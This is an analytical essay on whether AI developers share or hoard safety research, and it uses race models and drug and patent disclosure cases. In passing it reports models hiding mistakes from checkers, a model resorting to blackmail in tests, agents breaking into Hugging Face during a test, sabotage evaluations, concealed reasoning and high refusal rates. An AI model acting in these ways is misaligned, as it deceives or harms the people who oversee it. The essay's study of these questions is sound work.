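Suppose Alder has built a filter that stops its model from answering questions about making weapons. If Alder publishes the design, Birch can use it to make its own product safer, but not to train a better model. The public gains most, and Alder gains too if an accident at Birch would lead to restrictions on the whole industry.

Suppose Alder and Birch are competing AI developers, and Alder has a safety filter that would halve Birch's 10% chance of a serious accident. If an accident at Birch would cost Alder 30, sharing the filter would save Alder 1.5 on average. But if Alder would lose 2 in sales because its product no longer looked safer than Birch's, it keeps the filter. Models near a breakthrough can do more damage. If an accident would cost Alder 80, sharing would save it 4 on average, which is more than the 2 it would lose in sales, so it shares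 the filter.

Being close to a breakthrough can thus make a firm more willing to share this kind of work. The result could reverse if buyers also became much more worried about safety, because the sales Alder gives up might then grow faster than the cost of an accident.

### Findings that make the firm's own model look bad

If Alder discovers that its model hides its mistakes from the people checking it, Alder's customers need to know. Publishing the finding would also help other developers, whose models may have the same fault. Birch, a competitor, could use it to check its own model and to try to win Alder's customers, but would learn little about training.

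Closeness can matter even though no method leaks, because a regulator might order Alder to pause until it has fixed the fault. A pause long enough for Birch to complete one step hurts Alder exactly as much as giving Birch a method, so the temptation to keep quiet grows near the finish. The temptation would be weaker if the regulator paused both firms, because Alder would keep its lead.

### Measurements of an unreleased model

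A test of how well an unreleased model can break into computer systems is useful to governments and to the makers of the software it might attack. But if Alder publishes the results, Birch can also learn how much progress Alder has made. That may discourage Birch or spur it on, which is the central problem in Ding's model of safety warnings. If Alder's lead is contestable, it has reason to publish fewer such results as it nears a breakthrough.

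Alder can avoid the choice by showing the model only to an evaluator who keeps the results private until release. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested early versions of two Anthropic models, Claude Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7, before their release to see whether they would sabotage safety research. This gives a government early information while keeping it from rivals, but independent researchers have to wait.

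### Why sharing might survive

A developer that believes AI could cause a catastrophe has a much stronger reason to share safety research than the filter example suggests, because being ahead would not protect it from a catastrophe caused by a rival's model. Even a developer that is ahead and close to a breakthrough might not get there first, so it should want its rival's model to be safe.

Companies also have reputational and recruiting reasons to publish safety research. Outsiders can examine a published technique, so it is better evidence than a secret one that a company takes safety seriously. Researchers who fear a catastrophe will want whichever company builds the most capable model to have these techniques, and may not join a company that would keep its safety research private.

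Keeping safety research secret may also earn a company less than it appears to. Another reader of the LessWrong essay argued that business customers care about everyday failures but have no reason to choose a supplier for its lower catastrophic risk, because a catastrophe would affect them whichever supplier they picked. If so, a company loses few sales by publishing research that is relevant only to extreme risks.

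### Why firms might hoard it

Safety hoarding means keeping useful safety research private for commercial reasons. *On closed-door AI safety research* describes how this could be profitable. Companies that buy AI want it to be reliable, so a technique that stops a model from cheating on its tasks is a selling point as long as no competitor has it. If governments tighten the law, a developer that can already comply may win customers from those that can't.

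The risk of bad publicity also gives developers reason to stay silent. If a company published a technique that works but costs too much to use, people would ask why the company doesn't use it. Describing a danger without a solution also looks bad. One commenter on the essay recalled that many news articles vilified Claude when Anthropic reported tests in which it resorted to blackmail.

Everyday and catastrophic safety also overlap. A model that diverts computing power to its own tasks wastes a customer's money, and this may be an early sign of much more dangerous behavior. If so, a developer that keeps the fix secret as a selling point would also be withholding protection against catastrophe.

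All of these motives could strengthen near a breakthrough, when governments and the public will probably be paying more attention. The essay suggests that a company might hold back a safety discovery until the public cares enough to reward it. Waiting would be risky, because a rival might publish the same discovery first.

### What people inside the companies have reported

The essay draws on a search for publication policies and on what current and former employees said about them. The accounts from OpenAI conflict. Calvin French-Owen, a former employee, wrote in July 2025 that most of OpenAI's safety work "isn't published". Leo Gao, a researcher there, said that OpenAI publishes most of its research on existential risk, but acknowledged that colleagues might feel more pressure than Gao did. Steven Adler, another former employee, remembered resistance to research that drew attention to such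 risks. A former policy researcher said that work describing a problem was much harder to publish if it didn't offer a solution.

French-Owen and Gao could both be right. French-Owen was describing a large effort that dealt mostly with practical problems such as abuse and hate speech, while Gao was talking about a much smaller body of research.

A prominent Anthropic staff member said in late 2023 that the company's policy was to publish safety research even when this hurt it commercially, though it did not publish everything. Another said more recently that researchers were generally free to publish but weighed a paper's usefulness against the effort of writing it. The main evidence about Google DeepMind is its six-month embargo on strategic papers, but the reports about the embargo concern research in general.

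The author was confident that developers keep some safety research internal but much less confident about why. The author thought most of it probably had benign explanations. Writing a good paper takes weeks that a busy team may not have. Much safety work consists of small engineering improvements that journals would not want. Some findings would help criminals get round a model's safeguards, and some are too preliminary to publish without causing a false alarm. Another worry is that models trained on descriptions of misbehaving AI could learn to misbehave.

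These accounts come from a handful of people, and none compares a company's decisions when it was close to a breakthrough with its decisions when it was further away. They show that some safety research is unpublished, but not that companies are deliberately withholding it.

### Crash data from self-driving cars

The essay's clearest case of hoarding safety data comes from the self-driving car industry. For *My Precious Crash Data* (2025), Sandhaus, Hwang and colleagues interviewed 12 people at 12 organisations working on self-driving cars during 2023. They wanted to know why companies rarely share records of crashes and near-crashes beyond what the law requires, even though these records could make every company's cars safer.

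The interviewees agreed that sharing would be useful. One described cars from many companies driving around the San Francisco Bay Area and recording the same streets. Nor did they regard privacy as a serious obstacle, since companies can blur faces. What worried them was how much a rival could learn from the data:

- how the company defines a dangerous situation, such as treating a person lying on the road as a sign that a car has hit a cyclist
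- how it builds its machine learning systems, including sensors and prototypes it has not released
- where its cars tend to fail
- who might be legally responsible for a crash

Finding the important moments in a huge stream of recordings is also expensive. One company employed 600 to 700 people to label its data. An interviewee called the data "the new gold" and expected that whichever company developed solutions first would also reach the market first.

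Sandhaus and colleagues recruited interviewees through professional contacts and recorded employees' beliefs rather than what happened when a company shared data. Still, the study shows that people can see safety knowledge as private property while agreeing that everyone would benefit from it.

The comparison with driverless cars applies best to AI techniques that also raise capability. Companies cannot sell a driverless car that keeps crashing, so making the car safer is nearly the same job as making it work. A chatbot developer, however, can sell a model before it knows how to prevent rare but extreme harm. Its research on preventing such harm is less valuable to competitors than crash data are to a carmaker, and should be easier to share.

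### Rivals that work together

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own safety tests on each other's models and published the results. Each relaxed some of its safeguards so that the other could test the underlying model. OpenAI (2025) reported that Anthropic's models were good at not revealing secret instructions but less resistant than OpenAI's own reasoning models to users trying to get them to break their safety rules. On questions designed to provoke false statements, Anthropic's models refused to answer up to 70% of the time. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini refused less often but made more false statements.

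DeepMind had reportedly held back the same sort of finding, a weakness in a competitor's product. Here, each company knew in advance that the other would publish, so neither could treat publication as an attack. They also risked little, because the models were already on sale and OpenAI had launched the more capable GPT-5 before the results came out on 27 August. The exercise shows that close rivals can share unflattering results, but neither company had to reveal a hidden capability or a valuable training method.

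The two companies continued to cooperate in 2026, but in a different form. Their researchers mentored newcomers in a joint stream at MATS, a training programme for safety researchers, on subjects such as oversight and the inner workings of models (Future of Life Institute, *AI Safety Index*, 2026). Mentors can teach good questions and research habits without revealing their employers' newest techniques, so a programme like this could continue even if the companies published less.

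### Faults disclosed in 2026

From July to October 2026, developers disclosed a series of embarrassing incidents. In July, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Some disclosures came late, though a delay can include the time before the developer notices an incident.

An incident like the one at Hugging Face affects somebody outside the company who might discover the cause anyway, so the developer gains little from silence and looks much worse if the victim reports it first. Faults that only the developer can see are a better test of its openness. OpenAI disclosed one of these before June 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute. It had accidentally trained some released models using scores that depended on their written reasoning, which could teach a model to conceal its reasoning. OpenAI reported the mistake together with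 a fix and said it had found no clear sign of harm, so the disclosure also fits the former employee's remark that problems are easier to publish with solutions.

Research on how products affect their users is scarcer. For *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025), Strauss, Moure and colleagues searched 9,439 papers on generative AI by five companies and six American universities, from January 2020 to March 2025. Only 4% of the companies' papers dealt with high-risk areas such as medicine, finance, misinformation and persuasion. None of the papers they found on how AI influences behaviour covered addiction. Strauss and colleagues argue that companies avoid publishing evidence that could hurt sales or lead to lawsuits.

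But the universities' share was only 6%, even though they have no chatbots to sell. Commercial caution may explain part of the gap, though universities also lack the companies' records of how people use their products. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) describes a similar shortage in the results published with new models. Frontier developers usually publish capability scores but rarely report scores on tests of responsible AI, which covers matters such as fairness and privacy.

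### Counting safety papers

If developers had begun to hide most of their safety research as their models advanced, the number of papers they published would probably have fallen. The Future of Life Institute counted papers relevant to extreme risks. It started with a list that Zach Stein-Perlman of AI Lab Watch had compiled up to July 2025 and extended it to the end of May 2026.

| Company | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | January to May 2026 |
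|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 7 | 11 | 20 | 8 |
| OpenAI | 2 | 12 | 9 | 5 |
| Google DeepMind | 13 | 11 | 9 | 7 |
| Meta | 0 | 5 | 1 | 3 |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 |

The institute found no such papers from xAI, DeepSeek, Z.ai or Mistral. The lack of papers from DeepSeek is striking because the company has been so open about its training methods. A developer that trails the leaders may publish its methods freely and still contribute little to safety research.

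If Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind keep up their pace of early 2026, they will together publish 48 safety papers that year, up from 38 in 2025 and 22 in 2023. DeepMind's record also fits OpenAI's old prediction fairly well. Strauss and colleagues found signs that its published research on generative AI dropped steeply between 2023 and 2024, while its safety papers fell only from 13 to 11.

These figures cover only what companies published, and nobody outside the companies knows how much they held back. Safety teams may have grown faster than their output. The change in who compiled the list in 2025 could also have affected the totals. The list also doesn't separate techniques that raise capability from those that only reduce harm.

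Measuring safety research as a share of everything a company publishes also has problems. In *How much of AI labs research is safety*, Finke used an AI model to classify publications by title and found that safety's share was falling at Anthropic and rising at OpenAI. But the count missed many posts on Anthropic's separate alignment site. A commenter said that developers rarely publish research that improves frontier models, so the total leaves out much of their most important work. If a company stops publishing its training methods, safety's share of its publications rises even if it does no more safety research.

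OpenAI may no longer see safety research as it did in 2018. According to heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission*, the company's April 2026 principles shift the emphasis from the Charter towards the economic benefits of AI.

### Predictions that could fail

No count yet separates the four kinds of safety research, but researchers with access to the companies' records could test what the race models imply about each:

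- The delay between finishing a piece of research and publishing it should grow faster for techniques that also raise capability than for techniques that only reduce harm. If both delays grow equally, a general cause such as lack of time is more likely.
- Developers should go on publishing techniques that only reduce harm, even very near a breakthrough. A developer that advertised its models as safer while withholding such a technique, without any risk of misuse to justify it, would be strong evidence of safety hoarding.
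- Among the faults that developers disclose in their own models, a growing share should be ones that outsiders have already noticed. The prediction fails if developers keep reporting faults that only they could have found, especially faults they haven't fixed.
- Developers in a close race should show measurements of unreleased models to government testers but not to the public. The progress charts that OpenAI and Anthropic published in late 2026 already count against this, and it will have failed if such charts become routine.

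## Does telling rivals about dangers and progress make an AI race safer?

Software companies needed to hear about Claude Mythos Preview before somebody else built a model as good at breaking into their products. But everything Anthropic told the public on 7 April 2026 also reached OpenAI and every other competitor.

### What Anthropic told defenders and competitors

Defenders got most of the practical help privately. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), eleven launch partners, including Apple, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, could use the unreleased model to look for flaws in their own software. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. Anthropic offered them up to $100 million of free use.

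The public got much less detail. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) described some flaws that maintainers had already repaired, such as a 27-year-old bug that let an attacker crash any computer running the OpenBSD operating system. More than 99% of the flaws the model had found were still open to attack. For some of these, the paper gave only a hash, a short code computed from a document. Nobody can reconstruct the document from the hash, but anyone can check that the two match once the document is released. Anthropic promised to release each document within 135 days of reporting the flaw.

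Competitors could still learn a lot about Anthropic's progress. In a test on flaws in the Firefox browser, Mythos Preview wrote working attacks 181 times, while Claude Opus 4.6 had succeeded twice in several hundred attempts. Anthropic also published a 244-page model card, its first for a model it was not selling, according to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*. Google, a close competitor, was a launch partner and could use the model.

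Carlini and colleagues wrote that the model's ability to attack software came from general improvements in coding, reasoning and autonomy. Anthropic had not trained it specifically for this, which may have been the most useful detail for a rival. A developer already working on those skills could conclude that its own models would soon be able to do the same without any special technique.

It is unclear whether Anthropic's announcement made anyone speed up. Ding reports that OpenAI soon expanded a programme that gives vetted security specialists access to its models. But the programme had been running since February, and giving defenders more access does not itself accelerate research. Ding concludes that the public record is not enough to tell whether the announcement changed OpenAI's release schedule. Finding out would require comparing what OpenAI did after April with its earlier plans.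 Even if the plans had changed, OpenAI might have been reacting to the test scores rather than the warning.

### A warning that hints at progress

To separate the two, Ding models a warning with no test scores. Events unfold in this order:

1. Alder privately learns whether it has reached an advanced milestone and whether its model is dangerous. Dangerous findings are more common in advanced projects.
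2. If Alder has evidence of a danger, it decides whether to publish it. The evidence proves the danger but not the milestone.
3. If Alder publishes, defenders protect themselves.
4. Birch decides whether to keep to its planned pace or speed up.

In Ding's example, one project in five turns up a danger. Alder is advanced in 70% of those cases and in 10% of the others. Birch loses 3 if it speeds up, plus another 3 in expected accident losses if the danger is real. It gains 10 from speeding up if Alder is advanced and nothing otherwise. So after a warning, Birch should speed up only if it thinks Alder is at least 60% likely to be advanced.

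A warning is worth 4 to Alder, minus anywhere from 0 to 12 for the work of checking and redacting the evidence. If Birch speeds up, Alder loses 3 when it is advanced and 1 when it is not, because an advanced firm has a more valuable lead to protect. So an advanced Alder has more reason to keep quiet about the same danger.

Birch has to allow for advanced developers staying silent. If it ignored every warning, advanced and less advanced developers would be equally willing to report, and 70% of warnings would come from advanced ones, so Birch would do better to speed up. If it sped up after every warning, many advanced developers would stay silent. Only 44% of warnings would then come from them, and speeding up would not be worthwhile.

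The two pressures balance when Birch speeds up after 60.6% of warnings. Among developers that find a danger, 18.2% of the advanced ones report it, compared with 28.3% of the others. Exactly 60% of warnings then come from advanced developers, so Birch is indifferent between its two options.

In the example, the defenders' response to a warning lowers the chance of an accident by 3 percentage points, but if Birch decides to speed up, the chance rises by 4 points. On average, a warning still lowers the chance by about 0.6 points. Only 4.2% of projects lead to a warning, so the overall chance of an accident falls by just 0.0244 points.

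The result would be worse if Alder published test scores that proved it was advanced, as Anthropic arguably did. Birch would then speed up every time, and each warning would raise the risk of an accident by one point. Ding chose the numbers for illustration, so they aren't an estimate of the Mythos Preview announcement's effect. But the example is a reason to keep evidence of a danger separate from evidence of general progress where possible. Anthropic could not have separated them completely, because the danger was itself an advanced coding skill.

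Being close to the finish changes the stakes for both firms. Suppose an advanced Alder would lose 6 instead of 3 if Birch pursued it. By Ding's formulas, Birch would speed up after only 26.7% of warnings, and a slightly larger share of advanced developers, 20%, would report. Birch knows how much an advanced Alder could lose by speaking, so it treats a warning as weaker evidence of progress.

But Birch probably also has more to gain near the finish. If catching an advanced Alder is worth 12 to Birch instead of 10, Birch speeds up after 41% of warnings and only 12.8% of advanced developers report. In this model, closeness therefore makes advanced developers less likely to report only if it sufficiently raises their rivals' gain from catching up.

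### Telling only the defenders

Suppose Alder can instead report a danger to defenders without Birch finding out. The private report reaches fewer defenders, so it lowers the accident risk by 2 points instead of 3 and is worth 3.75 to Alder instead of 4. Ding finds that among developers that report dangers, about a third of the advanced ones would use the private channel, while all the less advanced ones would keep reporting publicly.

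Birch then speeds up after only 8.3% of public warnings. An advanced Alder gains 0.25 by going public and loses 3 if Birch speeds up, so if Birch sped up more often, every advanced developer would report privately. Public warnings would then come only from less advanced developers, and Birch would have no reason to speed up in response.

When developers can choose between channels, the share who report rises to 31.3% among advanced developers and 32.6% among the others. The overall chance of an accident falls by 0.1593 points, more than six times the drop with public warnings alone, even though some reports now reach fewer defenders.

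Anthropic's April disclosure combined public and private reporting. Private reporting alone would have concealed more from competitors, but it would also have left out defenders who were not on Anthropic's list. That list could never have been complete, because there were thousands of flaws in widely used software.

### When rewards for warnings backfire

A government might want to pay developers to report dangers, because they bear only part of the harm from an accident. In Ding's example, a public warning is worth 4 to Alder, of which only 0.75 comes from protecting the public and 3.25 comes from an outside reward. The table shows the effect of changing that reward when there is no private channel.

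| Outside reward for a warning | Share of warnings after which Birch speeds up | Change in the chance of an accident, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 11.4% | −0.0202 |
| 1.725 | 37.5% | −0.0394 |
| 3.25 | 60.6% | −0.0244 |
| 6.25 | 100% | +0.0767 |

A moderate reward works best because it gets Alder to issue warnings it would otherwise withhold. A larger one also persuades more advanced developers to report, which gives Birch more reason to react. Until Birch reacts to every warning, doubling the total value of a warning to Alder doubles both the number of warnings defenders get and the share that prompt Birch to speed up, so Birch speeds up four times as often. In this example, any reward above 4.2 makes accidents more likely than if nobody could issue warnings.

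An official who counted the warnings and checked their accuracy would miss this harm, which would appear only in Birch's research schedule. The official would see more warnings, all of them true, and 60% would still come from advanced developers until Birch was speeding up after every warning. Ding finds that offering the same reward for private reports limits the damage, because Birch then speeds up after 8.3% of public warnings, even if the reward is larger.

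In the model, voluntary warnings always reduce accidents if the developer gets no outside reward for giving them. Alder would suffer in an accident too, so it warns only if the protection outweighs the extra danger from pursuit. Ding notes that publicity can remove this guarantee, as a subsidy can. If a warning brings in customers, a developer may issue it even when the resulting race does more harm than the warning prevents. OpenAI's complaint about "fear-based marketing" therefore matters even if everything Anthropic said about the danger was true.

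Very small rewards can cause a different problem, in which nobody issues warnings. Birch might take a first warning as proof that Alder is advanced and speed up at once, and fear of that reaction could keep everyone silent. Ding considers this outcome fragile because a less advanced developer has the most to gain by breaking the silence, and Birch should realise that.

All of these results rest on the assumption that rivals can still overtake the leader, which fits the frontier developers of 2026. If Alder's lead were insurmountable, advanced developers would have an extra reason to warn of dangers, since the news would deter a rival as well as protect the public.

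### Telling rivals how close they are

A developer can also reveal its progress without mentioning any danger. In *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) ask whether a race is safer when everyone knows how capable the competitors are. They model two states building a dangerous military technology. Each state starts with some level of capability and decides how much of it to give up for safety. A state that gives up less is more likely to win, but also more likely to cause a disaster if it does. The same trade-off applies to companies.

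When the gap between rivals is public, they take more care if it is large and cut safety if it is small. Suppose that the better performer always wins, that full safety lowers performance by one unit, and that the payoffs are 1 for winning, 0.1 for losing to a rival that avoids disaster, and 0 for a disaster. A leader that is 0.9 units ahead can choose full safety and still win. A leader that is 0.45 ahead accepts a 50% chance of disaster, and one that is 0.09 ahead accepts a 90% chance.

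When each developer knows only its own capability, a strong one can be careful because it will probably win, while a weak one cuts safety because it expects to be behind. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that a race is usually safer when capabilities are public, but not when a small lead in performance nearly guarantees victory.

Their formulas show how large the exception can be. If the better performer always wins and capabilities range from 0 to 1, the chance of disaster is 63% with public information and 65% with private information. If capabilities range from 0 to 4, the chance is 21% with public information and 7.5% with private information.

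The wider range makes a race safer whether information is public or private, but it helps more when information is private. A race with public information is dangerous when the two sides are close, and doubling the range roughly halves the chance of that. With private information, the danger comes when both sides are weak, and the same doubling cuts the chance of that to a quarter.

When luck matters more, cutting safety does less to improve a state's chance of winning, and states that know they are close become careful again faster than states that are guessing. In the race that Emery-Xu and colleagues plot, public information becomes safer once a performance lead of 0.1 gives less than about a 65% chance of victory.

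Emery-Xu and colleagues expect a small research lead to matter less when nobody is sure what will work. In 1939 and 1940, for instance, estimates of how much uranium-235 a bomb would need ranged from one pound to 44 tons. As the remaining steps become clearer, a small lead is more likely to settle the outcome. Publishing everyone's capabilities could therefore reduce risk early in a race but increase it close to a breakthrough.

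Emery-Xu and colleagues use the Soviet launch of Sputnik in October 1957 to illustrate the danger when rivals are close. President Eisenhower made speed a priority for the American satellite programme only after the launch, and the first American satellite followed four months later. The example shows that public news can make a close rival hurry. It is weaker evidence about safety, because rushing a satellite did not risk a global disaster.

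### Stopping when the rival can't see it

In January 2026, an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, whether he would support a pause if every competitor paused too. "I think so," he answered. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) ask what would prevent two companies whose leaders share this view from pausing.

In one model of two rival firms, further development risks a disaster that would end both firms' profits, and the risk disappears once both have stopped for good. When each firm can see immediately that the other has stopped, neither goes beyond a certain level of danger, because a firm that stops there knows its rival will see it and stop too.

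Monitoring is imperfect if a firm learns only after a delay that its rival has stopped. During the delay, the firm that stopped first falls behind, and its rival's work may still cause the disaster. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, a race would lead to disaster after a year on average. Stopping together is worth ten years of current profit to each firm. Racing until disaster is worth 1.18 years of profit, and stopping alone without the rival ever noticing is worth 0.74.

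In this example, stopping first is worthwhile for a firm if its rival would stop in response and the news takes less than 15 years on average to reach that rival. The limit is this long because racing is so dangerous that even a small chance of a joint stop is valuable. If the news takes longer, both firms can rationally race until disaster, even though each would be more than eight times better off if they stopped together.

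Faster news does not completely solve the problem, because each firm can gain a little ground by continuing until it sees the other stop, so each would rather stop second. Fudenberg and Koh show that when news travels fast enough, the firms eventually stop, and the average delay shrinks in line with the time the news takes to arrive.

Distrust makes this worse. A modest improvement in monitoring can then end cooperation that a larger one would restore. Suppose each firm in the example thinks there is only about an 8% chance that the other would ever stop. If news takes more than about 2.3 years on average to arrive, both might still stop immediately, because waiting for confirmation would be too dangerous. If it takes between about seven months and 2.3 years, each prefers to wait for confirmation, so neither stops and the race always ends in disaster. If it takes less than seven months, stopping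 first becomes worthwhile, because a willing rival would probably follow in time.

### Pacing and hidden capability

Companies can also slow down without stopping. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can change speed at any time while safety research advances steadily. In this model, disaster becomes possible only when the more capable firm gets ahead of safety research. Racing means always developing at top speed. Pacing means the leader waits for safety research and, if necessary, its rival to catch up, and then both firms advance no faster than safety research allows.

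Suppose a firm that develops at top speed raises its own profit by 40% a year and lowers its rival's by 20%. Safety research moves at half that speed. If both firms race, each one's profit grows by 20% a year until a disaster ends the growth. If both develop only as fast as safety research, each one's profit grows by 10% a year with no risk of disaster.

If getting ahead of safety carries a constant disaster risk of less than 10% a year, neither firm will keep holding back, because the extra growth is worth more than the risk. Above 20%, a firm does better to hold back even if its rival keeps racing. Between those levels, each firm will do whichever it expects the other to do.

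In the middle range, pacing depends on whether each firm can see what the other is doing. If a firm's models stay hidden until release, it can race unnoticed for the whole delay and build a lead before its rival can respond. The table applies Fudenberg and Koh's formula to the same example, assuming the firms discount future profit at 25% a year.

| Yearly risk of disaster when development is ahead of safety | Longest delay before release at which both firms will keep pacing |
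|---|---|
| Below 10% | They race even if there is no delay |
| 11% | 8 months |
| 12% | 17 months |
| 15% | 4 years |
| 20% or more | Any delay |

Hidden capability therefore makes restraint hardest to sustain when the danger barely justifies it. With a risk of 11%, a firm that raced in secret for eight months would gain a lead equal to four months of work at top speed. Its rival would then start racing as well, but too late to erase that lead.

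In this version of the model, only released AI models create risk. That is unrealistic, since the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face were taking a test, not serving customers. If unreleased models can also cause a disaster, a firm that races in secret faces the danger before it earns any profit, so it has less reason to cheat than the table implies. But if it does cheat, the danger begins before outsiders can see it.

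Fudenberg and Koh suggest that an evaluator such as METR, working inside the companies, could shorten the delay. The progress charts that OpenAI and Anthropic published in late 2026 also shorten it somewhat, but a company that chooses when to publish a chart could still race between one chart and the next.

### Why the models give different advice

Emery-Xu and colleagues find that public information about capability increases risk when close rivals are in a decisive race, while Fudenberg and Koh find that visible progress makes restraint easier. The results differ because rivals can respond to each other's choices only in Fudenberg and Koh's model. Its firms keep watching each other, so each can slow down on condition that the other does. In Emery-Xu and colleagues' model, states learn each other's capability and then choose their level of safety once.

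A single announcement that two developers are nearly level could speed up a race, while regular evidence that both are moving at an agreed slower pace could help them keep to that pace. OpenAI and Anthropic's charts showed that progress had accelerated, which gives a rival reason to hurry, but they could also become a record that the companies use to check each other's promises.

Who should be told also depends on the information. Defenders need to know about a software flaw, while in Ding's example it is safer if the rival doesn't find out. For pacing, the rival needs to know, so a confidential report it never sees won't reassure it. One answer might be for an evaluator to keep the details private but tell competitors whether a company has stayed within an agreed limit. This would reveal less than full test scores, though it would still show competitors roughly how far the company could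 have got.

A wide gap between rivals reduces the danger in Emery-Xu's model, but it can make pacing harder, because a leader that waits for its rival gives up a larger advantage. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, a leader that is already far ahead of safety research may keep racing.

### What the models leave out

All four papers focus on two competitors, but several companies were close to the AI frontier in 2026. Fudenberg and Koh note that their argument for stopping together extends to more firms if everyone can see immediately who has stopped. Stopping together is harder when firms doubt one another. If a developer has four rivals and each independently has an 80% chance of stopping, the chance that all four stop is 41%.

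Leaks would weaken Ding's private channel. In the example, only advanced developers use it, so if Birch learned of a private report, it would know that Alder was advanced and would speed up. If 10% of private reports leaked, advanced developers would be more willing to report publicly, and the share of public warnings that Birch chases would rise from 8.3% to 18.3%. If more than about 52% leaked, no developer would use the channel. Leaked training methods would be a separate problem that these models don't cover, since in them neither firm learns how to build anything from the other's disclosures.

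The firms in these models also care only about their own losses. Fudenberg and Koh point out that companies would pace more readily if they cared about the harm a disaster would do to everyone else, as some people at AI companies plainly do. But if a company believes its rivals are reckless, concern for others could instead make it race to keep them from getting there first.

Finally, competitors in these models learn either the truth or nothing, so the models don't cover deception. In the late 1950s the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were turning out missiles "like sausages", and the US Air Force estimated that the Soviet Union had hundreds. Emery-Xu and colleagues recount that the United States built missiles rapidly in response, then learned in 1961 that it had 40 and the Soviet Union had 4. A developer that exaggerates its progress to impress investors could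 provoke its rivals in the same way. A developer that claims to be slowing down while it races could do more harm, because rivals that believed the claim and slowed down would fall behind and be less willing to slow down again.

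## What does compulsory disclosure achieve?

A developer may have less reason to stay silent or exaggerate if the law requires it to report and punishes false statements. Rules for AI are too new for anyone to have measured their effects. But economists have studied three older American rules, which required drug companies to publish trial results, inventors to publish patent applications sooner, and AT&T to let other companies use its patents for free.

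### A reporting duty that many drug companies ignore

The 2007 American law required companies and universities to register most drug trials beyond phase I on a public website, ClinicalTrials.gov, and to post a summary of the results there, normally within a year of the trial's end. At first, they did not have to post results for drugs that never won approval, so the requirement did not cover many failures. The Final Rule, which took effect in January 2017, extended it to those drugs.

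Cunningham, Ederer and colleagues compared companies' phase II trials before and after the Final Rule in *Disclosure and the Pace of Drug Development*. The share with public results within two years of finishing rose from 68% to 78%. For unsuccessful trials it rose from 60% to 75%, and for successful ones from 85% to 92%. The rule therefore increased disclosure most for unsuccessful trials, which companies had been more likely to hide.

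Compliance is still far from complete. DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre (2020), in *Compliance with Legal Requirement to Report Clinical Trial Results on ClinicalTrials.Gov*, blamed weak enforcement. They found that only 1,722 of 4,209 trials had reported on time and that 1,523 had posted nothing by September 2019, according to Health Exec's *More than half of clinical studies fail to post results*. These figures are worse than Cunningham's partly because they use a one-year deadline and include universities. In 2026 America's drug regulator, the FDA, found no results for 29.6% of the studies that the law very probably covers. It sent reminders to more than 2,200 companies and researchers that March.

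The FDA can fine an offender $10,000 a day for failing to report trial results. FDA Law Blog's *Results May Vary, But Reporting Shouldn’t* counted 232 preliminary warnings since 2013 and eight formal notices since 2021. The FDA's *ClinicalTrials.gov* enforcement list showed no fines as of July 2026. Russo's *FDA issues noncompliance letters to 2 biotechs over lack of trial data* (2026) reported that two more companies received notices that October. If hiding a failed trial for a year were worth $1 million to a company, and a full year's fine were $3.65 million, the company would gain financially from reporting only if it thought the chance of a fine was above 27%.

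Companies comply better with disclosure rules when they want something from the regulator. *Registration, results reporting, and publication bias of clinical trials supporting FDA approval* examined the trials behind approved psychiatric and neurological drugs. Only 10 of the 101 trials that predated the law's requirements had results on the website, but all 41 later trials did. The sample is small and leaves out drugs that failed to win approval, whose makers had less reason to cooperate.

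### What rivals did with the results

*Information Disclosure and Peer Innovation* (Hsu, Lee and colleagues, 2024) found that companies became about 5% more likely to suspend a drug project after the 2007 law, and started fewer new ones. The change was greater in diseases where companies ran most of the trials. Where universities ran more of them, a 2004 rule set by medical journals had already made many details public.

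Before the law, a company usually knew when a rival had suspended a project but not what the trial had found. Learning of a suspension made the company less likely to suspend its own project, presumably because it faced less competition. Once the law let companies read the details of failed trials, they could see why a rival's project had failed, and a rival's suspension made them more likely to stop too.

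After the law, patients suffered fewer serious side effects from the affected companies' drugs, but fewer new drugs were in development. Hsu and colleagues roughly estimate that the health gained from safer drugs equalled 8.8% of the burden of disease in the groups they compared, and that the health lost through fewer projects was almost as large, at 8.3%.

Disclosure can also make companies wait for one another's results. After the Final Rule, according to Cunningham and colleagues, the median length of a phase II trial rose from about 700 days to about 900, and the share of phase I trials that led to another trial within a year fell from nearly 70% to less than half. Other changes in the industry could explain these differences. There is better evidence in the timing of new trials. From 2017, companies were less likely to start a trial when many related ones had finished but not yet reported,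 a pattern that did not exist earlier.

Wang found that the same expansion of reporting increased the number of new trials, mostly of existing drugs. That is hard to reconcile with a general slowdown, but both studies suggest that companies used rivals' results to avoid risky exploration of their own.

If Alder had to publish its failed training experiments, Birch might likewise wait for the next report before starting its own experiments. A delay that is bad for patients might be welcome in AI if it gave safety research time to catch up. But Birch would risk losing a winner-take-all race by waiting, so it might instead use Alder's failures to go faster.

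### Patent applications after 18 months

American inventors could once keep a patent application secret until the patent office granted the patent. In 2000, that took about three and a half years on average. Failed applications stayed secret. A 1999 law required the office to publish applications 18 months after filing, starting with those filed on 29 November 2000. Inventors could opt out if they gave up patent protection abroad. Inventors whose applications were published could later claim royalties from anyone who had used the invention before the patent was granted.

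Twenty-six Nobel laureates had warned the Senate that early publication would harm inventors. *Patent Publication and Innovation* (Hegde, Herkenhoff and Zhu, 2022) tested the effects of early publication by comparing 316,563 American applications with European applications for the same inventions. Europe already published applications after 18 months, so the law should have affected only the American applications.

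After the law, the American patents received 14.7% more citations from later patents over ten years, and the first few citations arrived at least a quarter sooner. Very similar patents became less common and inventors abandoned fewer applications, which suggests companies were duplicating less of each other's work. Research spending did not fall, and companies whose inventions the law had exposed about 16 months earlier than average raised theirs by 4%. *Patent Publication and the Market for Ideas* found that biomedical inventors licensed their inventions about ten months sooner.

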